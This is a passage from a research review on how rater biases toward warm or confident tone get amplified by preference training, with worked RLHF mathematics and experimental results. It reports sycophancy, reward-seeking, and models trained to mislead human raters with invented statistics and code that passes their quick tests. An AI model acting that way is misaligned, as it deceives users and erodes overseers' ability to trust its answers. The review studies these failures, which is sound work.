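These figures share the main weakness of Arena's win rates, because Findeis and colleagues looked at one trait at a time. A longer answer has more room for friendly remarks, and longer answers won in all three datasets. The label for factual correctness is also unreliable. When two of the researchers labeled a sample by hand, Gemini's single vote matched their pick 64% of the time for correctness, compared with 84% for confidence. They did not check friendliness or empathy. The table therefore suggests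 but does not establish that correctness matters more to voters than enthusiasm does.

### What people say they value and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the PRISM dataset to compare people's stated preferences with their ratings. The 1,396 participants first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then held conversations with AI models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers.

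The researchers estimated how ratings changed with twelve features of the text. They compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for the model and display order. The table shows the change in rating for an increase of one standard deviation in each feature.

| Feature | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
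| Validation phrases, such as "great question" | +0.09 |
| Phrases urging caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

The two measures of tone made almost no difference, although the ratings within a conversation typically spanned 52 points. Findeis and colleagues found that friendlier answers won 62% of the time in the same dataset. Differences between raters or prompts cannot explain much of the gap between these results, so most of it must come from the methods.

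The two estimates use different measures of tone. Chen and colleagues used a rule-based sentiment score and a list of set phrases. An answer can be kind without any of those phrases, and "absolutely" counts as validation even in "absolutely not". The estimates also differ in what they adjust for. Some of the apparent reward for friendliness is probably due to length, which Chen and colleagues took into account. They also gave each model its own average, so if people liked a consistently warm model, that preference was attributed to the model rather than its tone. The 0.19 points may therefore underestimate the effect of warmth, and the 62% probably overestimates it.

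Chen and colleagues found no clear sign, for either measure of tone, that an average near zero hid groups of people with opposite tastes. For positive sentiment, they did estimate sizable variation between conversations, at 0.14 on a scale where the average effect of length was 0.23. Positive wording may have helped in some conversations and hurt in others, as one would expect if people want warmth only where it fits, but the study did not examine which conversations those were.

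People's stated priorities did not reliably predict which wording they rewarded. Participants rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average, but gave almost no credit to phrases urging caution. Across seven qualities, people who cared more about a quality did not give noticeably more credit to the text feature meant to represent it, though they did favor models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality.

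Participants rated factuality as very important and perceived longer answers as more factual, so a person who sincerely wants facts could end up rewarding length. Confident wording might have a similar effect, because Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed errors in assertive answers, but none of the twelve features measured confident wording. The survey also did not ask about warmth or cheerfulness, so it cannot show whether people reward more friendliness than they say they want.

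### Why voters and LLM judges seem to disagree

Arena's voters and LLM judges disagree most clearly about cheerfulness, which voters favored and judges penalized, most recently in the October 2026 retest of CALM. They disagree less about anger. Answers in Arena's "negative" category, which includes frustrated and dismissive ones, lost to answers in every other tone. Arena has no comparable figures for sadness or fear.

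MultiPref, in which people and GPT-4-Turbo labeled the same pairs of answers, gives evidence against the simplest explanation, that humans and machines have different tastes. Findeis and colleagues list the five traits on which the groups of raters differed most, so the difference on any other trait can be at most about 0.06 in strength. Friendliness, empathy and enthusiasm are not on the list. Their strengths among human raters were 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09, so GPT-4-Turbo must have favored them too. Yet in CALM, the same model changed most of its verdicts when the better answer sounded sad, angry or fearful.

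GPT-4-Turbo, however, favored formal language somewhat more than human raters did, with a strength of 0.17 compared with 0.10 to 0.13. This fits Ghate and colleagues' finding that models leaned towards answers that were both cold and formal. Human raters also differ among themselves. Experts in MultiPref favored length and formatting less strongly than non-experts did. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed separate model rankings for 115 active Arena users because a single average overlooks individual preferences.

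The type of task probably explains more of the disagreement, since CALM tests tone only on math and science questions, whereas Arena and MultiPref include advice, creative writing and casual conversation. Arena could check this by calculating the effect of tone on its existing votes for math prompts separately. If voters also rejected cheerful answers to those prompts, much of the apparent disagreement would disappear.

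How the tone entered the answers also matters. In CALM, GPT-4-Turbo added it to finished explanations. On Arena, the enthusiasm was part of the answer from the start and may have come with more detail or a better response to the request. LLM judges may have been rejecting clumsy rewrites while voters rewarded fuller answers, without either group reacting much to cheerfulness itself.

Separating these explanations would take an experiment in which people and LLM judges compare plain and cheerful versions of the same answers to math problems and everyday requests. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting on Arena, and the same design would work for tone.

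## The mathematics of how a rating bias becomes model behaviour

Preference training can turn a modest majority among raters into a near-certainty in the trained model. How far it goes depends on β (beta), the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A low β lets the model move further. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the result is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

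Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, π is the probability after training, and r is the reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this standard result and tests it in real training runs.

The exponential comes from the way the penalty grows. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. Per unit of probability moved, the change adds the difference in reward and subtracts β times the difference in ln(π/π₀). These cancel for every pair of answers only if ln(π/π₀) equals r/β plus a constant, and exponentiating both sides gives the formula.

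### A worked example with warm answers

Suppose a model answers a question warmly 30% of the time and neutrally the rest, with equal accuracy. Raters prefer the warm version in 64% of comparisons, the rate at which very positive answers beat neutral ones in Arena's votes. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 64% win rate corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.575. Training then multiplies the odds of a warm answer by exp(0.575 / β). The last column shows a model that starts with only 5% warm answers.

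| β | Odds multiplied by | Warm answers, starting at 30% | Warm answers, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | 43% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 58% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 314 | 99% | 94% |

At β = 1, the multiplier is the raters' own odds of 64 to 36. At β = 0.5 it is the square of those odds, and at β = 0.1 it is their tenth power. A low β therefore amplifies much smaller biases too. If raters preferred the warm version only 52% of the time, training at β = 0.1 would raise its share from 30% to 49%.

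The numbers are illustrative. Arena's 64% includes the effects of other differences between answers, and the meaning of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. The example also treats warmth as either present or absent, but in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people liked moderately relationship-seeking models best. A reward model that had learned this pattern would push a model towards moderate rather than maximum warmth.

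### When the warm answer is wrong

Now suppose the warm answer is wrong and the neutral one is right. Warmth is still worth 0.575, and an error costs 2 points if the rater notices it. If raters notice it with probability d, the wrong answer wins with probability

(1 − d) · σ(0.575) + d · σ(0.575 − 2)

The first σ term, 0.64, is the probability that the wrong answer wins when raters miss the error, and the second, 0.19, is the probability that it wins when they notice. If raters notice the error half the time, the wrong answer wins about 42% of comparisons. If they notice it less than about 31% of the time, the wrong answer wins the majority, and a reward model trained on those comparisons learns to score it higher.

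Training amplifies the preference of the majority of raters. When raters catch the error 50% of the time, the wrong answer's reward is 0.34 lower than the right one's, and training at β = 0.1 cuts the wrong answer's share from 30% to about 1.5%. When they catch it 20% of the time, the wrong answer's reward is 0.20 higher, and the same training raises its share from 30% to 77%. A fairly small change in how carefully raters check can determine whether training removes an error or makes it the usual answer.

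A tone can favour a wrong answer both by pleasing raters and by hiding its errors. If the tone lowered detection from 50% to 25%, the wrong answer's win rate would rise from 42% to 53%, even with the same bonus for tone. Assertive wording may work this way, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive answers.

The example leaves out answers that are both warm and right, which would score higher than the other two kinds. Suppose 80% of a model's answers start out neutral and right, 20% are warm and wrong, and raters notice 20% of errors. At β = 0.1, the wrong answers would grow to 66%. But if 5 of the 80 percentage points were warm and right instead of neutral and right, the wrong answers would shrink to about 9%, because the warm, right answers would become the majority. A bias towards warmth therefore threatens accuracy most where the model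 rarely gives answers that are both warm and right, perhaps because the truth is unwelcome.

### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

Collecting more ratings reduces random error. With 100 independent labels, the measured win rate of a warm answer typically misses the true rate by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 labels by about half a point. But if raters share a taste for warmth, the measured rate approaches 64%, and adding labels only makes the estimate of that biased rate more precise.

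Raters' opposing tastes can cancel out. If half the raters gave warmth a bonus of 0.575 and the other half gave it an equal penalty, warm and neutral answers would each win half the time. Careless raters who choose at random pull every win rate towards 50%, which weakens the signal for correctness as well as for warmth. If a fifth of the labels were random, a 64% win rate would fall to about 61%.

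Checking whether raters agree with each other does not solve the problem either. A developer who discards raters who often disagree with the majority will keep those who share the majority's bias and may lose the few who resist it.

Raters' own feelings could be another source of shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could change which answers raters prefer. If stressful conditions persisted and moved judgments in one direction, the shift would not average out, even if the raters worked independently. If the conditions also made raters' judgments correlated, extra labels would add less information. For example, 1,000 labels with a pairwise correlation of 0.05 give an average only about as precise as 20 independent labels would.

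Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested this hypothesis. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from workers who screen harmful content, and less comes from people who compare AI answers. Some companies may move workers between the two jobs. Testing the hypothesis would require records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks, which preference datasets usually lack.

### When training amplifies a trait

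Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Their results on training apply to any measurable trait of an answer, so they also cover tone. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change in its share is

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the trait's share before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among answers with and without it, and Z is the average over all answers. In the warmth example at β = 1, with the neutral reward set to 0, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.777 / 1.233, or 13 points, which takes warm answers from 30% to 43%.

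The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and is zero when p is 0 or 1. This mechanism therefore cannot shift a model towards a wrong answer it never gives, however much raters would like that answer, and it has more effect on models that are uncertain.

When β is high and training changes little, the shift is approximately p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward, divided by β. For the warmth example, this gives 12 points at β = 1, close to the exact 13. At β = 0.1 the approximation fails, giving an impossible 121 points.

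Under stronger training, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average score. Suppose neutral answers all score 0, while 90% of warm answers score −0.5 and 10% score 2. Warm answers then average −0.25, and gentle training with β = 10 makes them slightly rarer. At β = 1, the few high-scoring warm answers gain so much probability that warmth becomes more common, so a developer who checked only the average reward would wrongly predict a decrease.

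Shapira and colleagues also related the reward for agreement to the raters' choices. For every pair in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, they converted the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds, then averaged the results. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrective ones if and only if this average is positive.

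A tone can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. If warm answers won 60% of the time in nine tenths of pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, they would win 54% overall. Their average log-odds would still be slightly negative, because a 60% win rate has log-odds of only about 0.4, while a 1% win rate has log-odds of about −4.6. A tone's overall win rate is therefore not enough to predict its average reward.

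The researchers tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply. For each question, they generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on questions where it had the higher average score and less common on the others.

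That experiment supports the predicted direction of change, but it tested agreement, which is a matter of content rather than tone. The 30% to 40% figure also comes from answers that the researchers instructed a model to write, half on each side, so it does not measure how often training would increase sycophancy in ordinary conversations.

The theory also suggests subtracting β · ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of answers that show an unwanted trait, whenever that number is positive. For warmth in the worked example, the penalty would be 0.575 at any β, and warm answers would stay at 30%. Shapira and colleagues proved that this penalty prevents an increase in the trait with the smallest possible change to the trained model, but they did not test it. The method also needs a reliable detector of the trait.

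### Traits that spread because they accompany quality

If warm answers in the training data are usually also the better ones, a reward model can learn to favour warmth even if raters don't like it. Suppose the true reward is a · warmth + b · quality. If warmth and quality always take the same value in the data, the data determine only the sum a + b, and a reward model based entirely on warmth fits as well as one based entirely on quality. But when the model being trained produces an answer that is warm but poor, the first reward model gives it a high score and the second a low one.

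*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) overstates its case in arguing that no amount of preference data can solve this problem for sycophancy, because agreement goes along with perceived quality. More data of the same kind will not help, but pairs that match quality and vary only tone can separate tone from quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues' added pairs did something similar for jargon and vagueness. However, if the raters themselves prefer the tone, such pairs will measure the bias but not remove it.

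Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied how traits spread even when the reward is exactly right. They borrowed the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how the average of a trait changes under selection. For a trait that can be read from an answer's text, it says

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s measures the trait in an answer, ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together.

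Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 60% of the right answers are warm, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. If training that rewards only correctness raises the share of right answers to 90%, right answers have ω = 1.8 and wrong ones have ω = 0.2. The covariance is therefore 0.08, and the share of warm answers rises from 50% to 58%. When training only changes the balance between right and wrong answers, as here, the share of warm answers cannot exceed the 60% found among right answers, but a direct bonus for warmth could raise it further.

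A model can also learn the accompanying trait as a shortcut. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the researchers varied how often the hints were right. When at least half were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. A random guess among the four options would be right 25% of the time, so following the hints was a good strategy for a model that presumably found the arithmetic hard. A model could learn warmth in the same way if warmth helped it earn rewards, but the comparison is loose because a friendly opening doesn't reveal an answer as a hint does.

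*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study reward-seeking, in which an AI model aims at whatever its grader rewards instead of the intended task. Reward-seeking can work on many kinds of task, and in this model it can start out rare and still dominate if training is varied enough.

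By the same logic, a tone that raters like in poems, advice and homework help should spread more readily than one they like only in poems. Nobody has shown this for tone, and the evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used Olmo 3, an open model, to repeat an earlier experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, and did not find that training increased reward-seeking.

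### How real training departs from the formula

The formula describes training that has reached its best possible balance, which real runs may not reach. Wang and colleagues tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already had some preference training. They changed how much its reward model valued headings, bold type, lists and closing summaries, forecast each effect, and then continued training. Each forecast was proportional to the covariance between the feature and the change in reward, measured on answers the model gave just before the change.

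It correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent sign, and explained 82% of the variation in headings, lists and length after 200 more training steps. These figures leave out two of the eight altered reward models, under which answers grew uncontrollably long. So the direction of a bias is fairly predictable in the short run, at least for formatting.

The formula was much less accurate in predicting the size of the effect. Wang and colleagues raised the reward for headings and lists and trained at three values of β. Cutting β to a quarter should have made the eventual increase in formatting about four times as large, but the increase was less than twice as large. During the first 30 steps, β made almost no difference. Early in training, how far a bias spreads depends mainly on the number and size of the training steps.

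This matters because developers may use very low values of β. Wang and colleagues mostly used 0.005. At that value, according to the formula, a reward advantage of 0.05 would raise the share of warm answers from 30% to more than 99.9%. Real training would probably stop well short of that. The researchers suggest that the training procedure itself limits how far the model changes, as if β were about 0.003 to 0.007 higher.

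The restraint did not appear when they lowered the reward for headings, a common feature. The model at first changed as forecast, but by step 200 it had changed two to three times as much as forecast. If tone behaves like formatting, a developer who penalizes warmth to correct a bias could end up with a much colder model than intended.

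## What happened when models were trained on tone-sensitive ratings

Preference training tends to make models express more confidence, and in one disputed experiment it made their wrong answers more convincing. It is less clear whether making a model warmer also makes it less accurate. Recent results suggest that training for warmth harms a model's honesty under pressure more than its factual knowledge.

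### Stated confidence before and after preference training

Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether training on ratings had made Llama 2 sound more assertive, because they compared it with another company's model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of the same model from before and after preference training, using Llama 3 8B (trained with RLHF) and Tulu 2 7B (trained with direct preference optimization). Each version answered commonsense questions and scored its own confidence from 0 to 10. The confidence scores varied widely before preference training, but most were near the top of the scale afterwards.

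Reward models were a likely cause. The researchers took good and bad answers from RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each, such as "Confidence: 9". Given the same answer with a high score and with a low one, the reward models consistently preferred the version with the high score, even if the answer was bad. When a bad answer had a high score and a good answer had a low one, they chose the bad answer much more often than they did without the scores. A number at the end of an answer differs from assertive wording, but Fein and colleagues later found a similar penalty for hedged sentences.

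Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they trained the reward model on extra pairs that favored high confidence for good answers and low confidence for bad ones. In the second, they kept the reward model as it was and changed how training used its scores:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score for the answer without its confidence rating, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At 90% stated confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points, and an answer that scores one point below average loses 0.8 points.

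The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions that it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence. The last column adds the two figures before it, which gives the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, and a figure somewhat above that average otherwise.

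| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 20.8 | 93% |
| Ordinary preference training | 76.4% | 17.3 | 94% |
| With the retrained reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 | 89% |
| With the changed calculation | 77.0% | 4.6 | 82% |

Both remedies reduced overconfidence without lowering accuracy. But ordinary preference training also reduced the calibration error, although Leng and colleagues describe it as making calibration worse. For Llama 3 8B, the error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons across six sets of questions. Accuracy usually rose, while stated confidence was already so high that it had little room to rise. The study therefore gives better evidence that preference training raises stated confidence than that it widens the gap between confidence and accuracy.

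On these questions, the remedies mainly lowered the model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 58% of the time after ordinary training, 58% with the changed calculation, and 56% with the retrained reward model. Guessing would give 50%. Neither remedy needs a list of correct answers, because both treat preferred or high-scoring answers as good ones. That makes them easy to use, but a reward model that gives high scores to polished mistakes would train a model to be confident about them.

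Stated confidence rises much more when training starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions. On a set of easy science questions, a Llama model's average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4% while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%, so it went from 33 points underconfident to 8 points overconfident. Developers often combine instruction training with preference training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change came from ratings.

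Models that state high confidence in an answer may still abandon it when challenged. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models taken from different stages of training. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, regardless of how strongly it had favored them. When the objection named another option, most of these versions abandoned strongly favored answers about as readily as weakly favored ones.

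Ratings cannot be the only reason for this, because some of the versions that gave way had only learned to imitate example answers and had no preference training. Yao and colleagues also found that base models deferred to a claim placed in the question, and more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training improves a model's answers or only people's opinion of them. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program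 was correct and could run tests on it. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of arguments in the same kind of task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated the quick checks people had made in a pilot study.

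| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training with the second reward model, raters misjudged 58.5% of the reading model's answers, more than the 50% expected from guessing. Lack of effort does not explain the errors, since raters used the full three minutes both before and after training.

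Tone probably played a small part in this, because training mostly changed the content of the answers. The trained reading model invented more believable statistics, picked out misleading quotations and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests.

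The reading result is also in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o classified nearly nine in ten of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. Under these conditions, a model can earn more reward mainly by arguing better rather than by being right.

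Chandna and colleagues repeated the Arena-based training with full passages, switched from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy now rose to more than 70% as the reward increased. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage explains much of the improvement. They did not repeat the study with human raters, retrain with the other reward model, or rerun the programming task, where the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

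In a reply printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues explain that they withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to read a long source, and that shortening prompts is common in training software. Raters often lack that time, so the experiment is still informative about training with poor supervision, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary preference training. The two sets of results fit the theoretical prediction that training spreads errors raters seldom notice and removes errors they usually notice.

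### Training models to be warm

A preference for warmth among raters would be more worrying if warmth itself made models less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in the study whose measure of warmth appears earlier in this report. The version published in Nature in April 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), adds GPT-4o to the comparison with cold training.

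The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, and had another model rewrite each answer to be warmer without changing its meaning. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the warm answers. The experiment shows how warmth affects a model, but it used no raters or reward models, so it doesn't show whether ratings lead to warmth.

Warm training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above this average.

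The difference between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm models did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and math, except that Llama 8B scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

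In the most important check, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The resulting models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Training on these conversations therefore did not necessarily make a model less accurate. But the cold answers were also more direct and concise, and the researchers did not train a model on the unrewritten answers.

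### The same conversations without warm rewriting

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added the missing comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They prepared three versions of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One kept the original answers and another made every answer warm. The third matched the tone to the request, with direct answers to factual questions, firm ones to mistaken users, professional ones on medical and legal matters, and warm ones to people seeking support. The researchers trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version.

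The table shows scores averaged over the three models. The honesty test measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt presses it to support a false claim.

| Test | Before training | Original answers | All warm | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| Medical exam questions | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
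| Honesty under pressure | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |

Training on the original answers lowered the three factual scores about as much as training on warm ones, so warm wording cannot explain most of the loss in these models. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the training data, which are long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

The warm answers had been rewritten and the original ones had not, so any improvements by the rewriter could hide some harm from warmth. Comparing the warm and matched-tone versions is fairer because both were rewritten. Their factual scores were within about two points of each other, but the warm version's honesty score was 15 points lower.

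The small loss of accuracy in the earlier study's cold models is harder to explain. The newer study used smaller models than any given cold training in the earlier one, and trained them on almost ten times as many conversations at twice the learning rate. This heavier training probably disrupted more of what the models had learned before. Llama 8B, the smallest model in the earlier study, was also the only one in that study to lose general knowledge. The newer results therefore do not rule out a larger effect of warmth in bigger models, where training may do little other damage.

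Shi and colleagues' results also don't contradict the finding that warm models agree more often with false beliefs. Their sycophancy test was so hard that the models sided with the user more than 93% of the time even before training, which left little room for agreement to increase.

### Training data closer to the tests

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. GPT-4o wrote the answers, either in a warm tone throughout or in a tone matched to the task. After warm training, no model's score on trivia, common misconceptions or medical exams changed by more than 3 points, but honesty under pressure fell in all three models.

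| Model | Honesty before training | All warm | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The test has only 125 questions, so chance could explain the smaller changes, but all three models moved in the same direction. Matched tone did better than uniform warmth each time. Some of that advantage may come from content, because the matched set included firm replies to mistaken users, and firm replies are more likely to say plainly that the user is wrong. The researchers also did not train a version on only neutral answers.

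Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had less predictable effects. With the warmth instructions from the earlier study, GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73% to 62%, while Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%. Honesty rose from 12% to 44% for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 50% to 38% for Llama. Part of the trivia drop may be an artifact of exact-match scoring, which can reject a correct answer because it is chattier.

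The original claim was too broad. Training a model to sound warm does not seem to remove much factual knowledge, at least in small models with suitable training data. The claim that it makes models more likely to agree with false statements is better supported, both by the earlier study's tests with stated false beliefs and by the newer study's honesty scores. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to use the same rewriter to produce warm, neutral and cold versions of the same answers, and include large models.

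### Rewarding empathy directly

One small experiment comes much closer to training on tone-sensitive ratings. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on 3,000 emotional messages, each with a description of the user and the situation. An LLM judge scored how well the model understood the user's feelings, how warmly it replied and whether it met the user's unspoken need. These scores made up most of the reward. The judge also scored qualities such as clarity and accuracy, which counted for less, but it had no reference answers to check against.

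The model's counseling answers improved from 3.59 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. Its scores for trivia and for honesty under pressure each fell by about 6 percentage points. Its scores for common misconceptions and mathematics stayed the same, and its medical exam score rose by 2 points.

These losses are only suggestive. Six points on the honesty test amount to seven or eight questions, which could easily be chance. The trivia result is firmer because it rests on 500 questions, but exact matching may again have penalized chattier answers. The researchers trained one model once and did not repeat the training on the same messages with a reward for something other than empathy. The trivia loss could therefore come from the emotional training material rather than the empathy reward.

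No comparable experiment here rewarded anxious, sad or angry answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a commercial product involved ratings by ordinary users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The problem was in the content of the model's answers as well as their tone. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

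OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

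The checks before release missed the problem, and none of them measured sycophancy. Automated tests of behavior generally had good results. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. This would be expected if users enjoy agreement, as they did in the conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so the trial repeated the bias of the training signal instead of exposing it.

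Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Several were more concerned about its changed tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results from users and decided to launch, a decision it later called wrong.

On the night of Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues later supported this concern, as relationship-seeking models became less appealing over time.

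OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

This is strong evidence that a company can train on user ratings, check the result with more user ratings and still release a model that many people find excessively flattering. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up signal alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison without that signal. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the reading experiment, accept that optimizing for user feedback has misled people in real products, but they distinguish this from training on the judgments of paid annotators, who have less reason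 to enjoy flattery meant for someone else.

### Agreement and coldness in models of 2026

More recent models are still too agreeable, and making them less so can make them cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 500 conversations. Of these, 390 tested whether the model would agree when it should not, and 110 tested whether it would withhold some validation that the user deserved. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic, and about a third of those failures were severe. Failures to validate were rare, at 5.5% or less for seven of the eight models.

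The researchers then instructed the models to put accuracy first. All eight became less sycophantic, but seven failed significantly more often to give users appropriate validation, and about half the new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four assistants, a shorter instruction about accuracy caused the same problem in three. An instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still caused it in two.

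These were changes to instructions, and training might separate sycophancy from kindness more cleanly. Two of the three models improved slightly on counseling questions after matched-tone training, which gives some reason to hope so. The third, Qwen3 8B, got worse at counseling even though its honesty score rose by 20 points.
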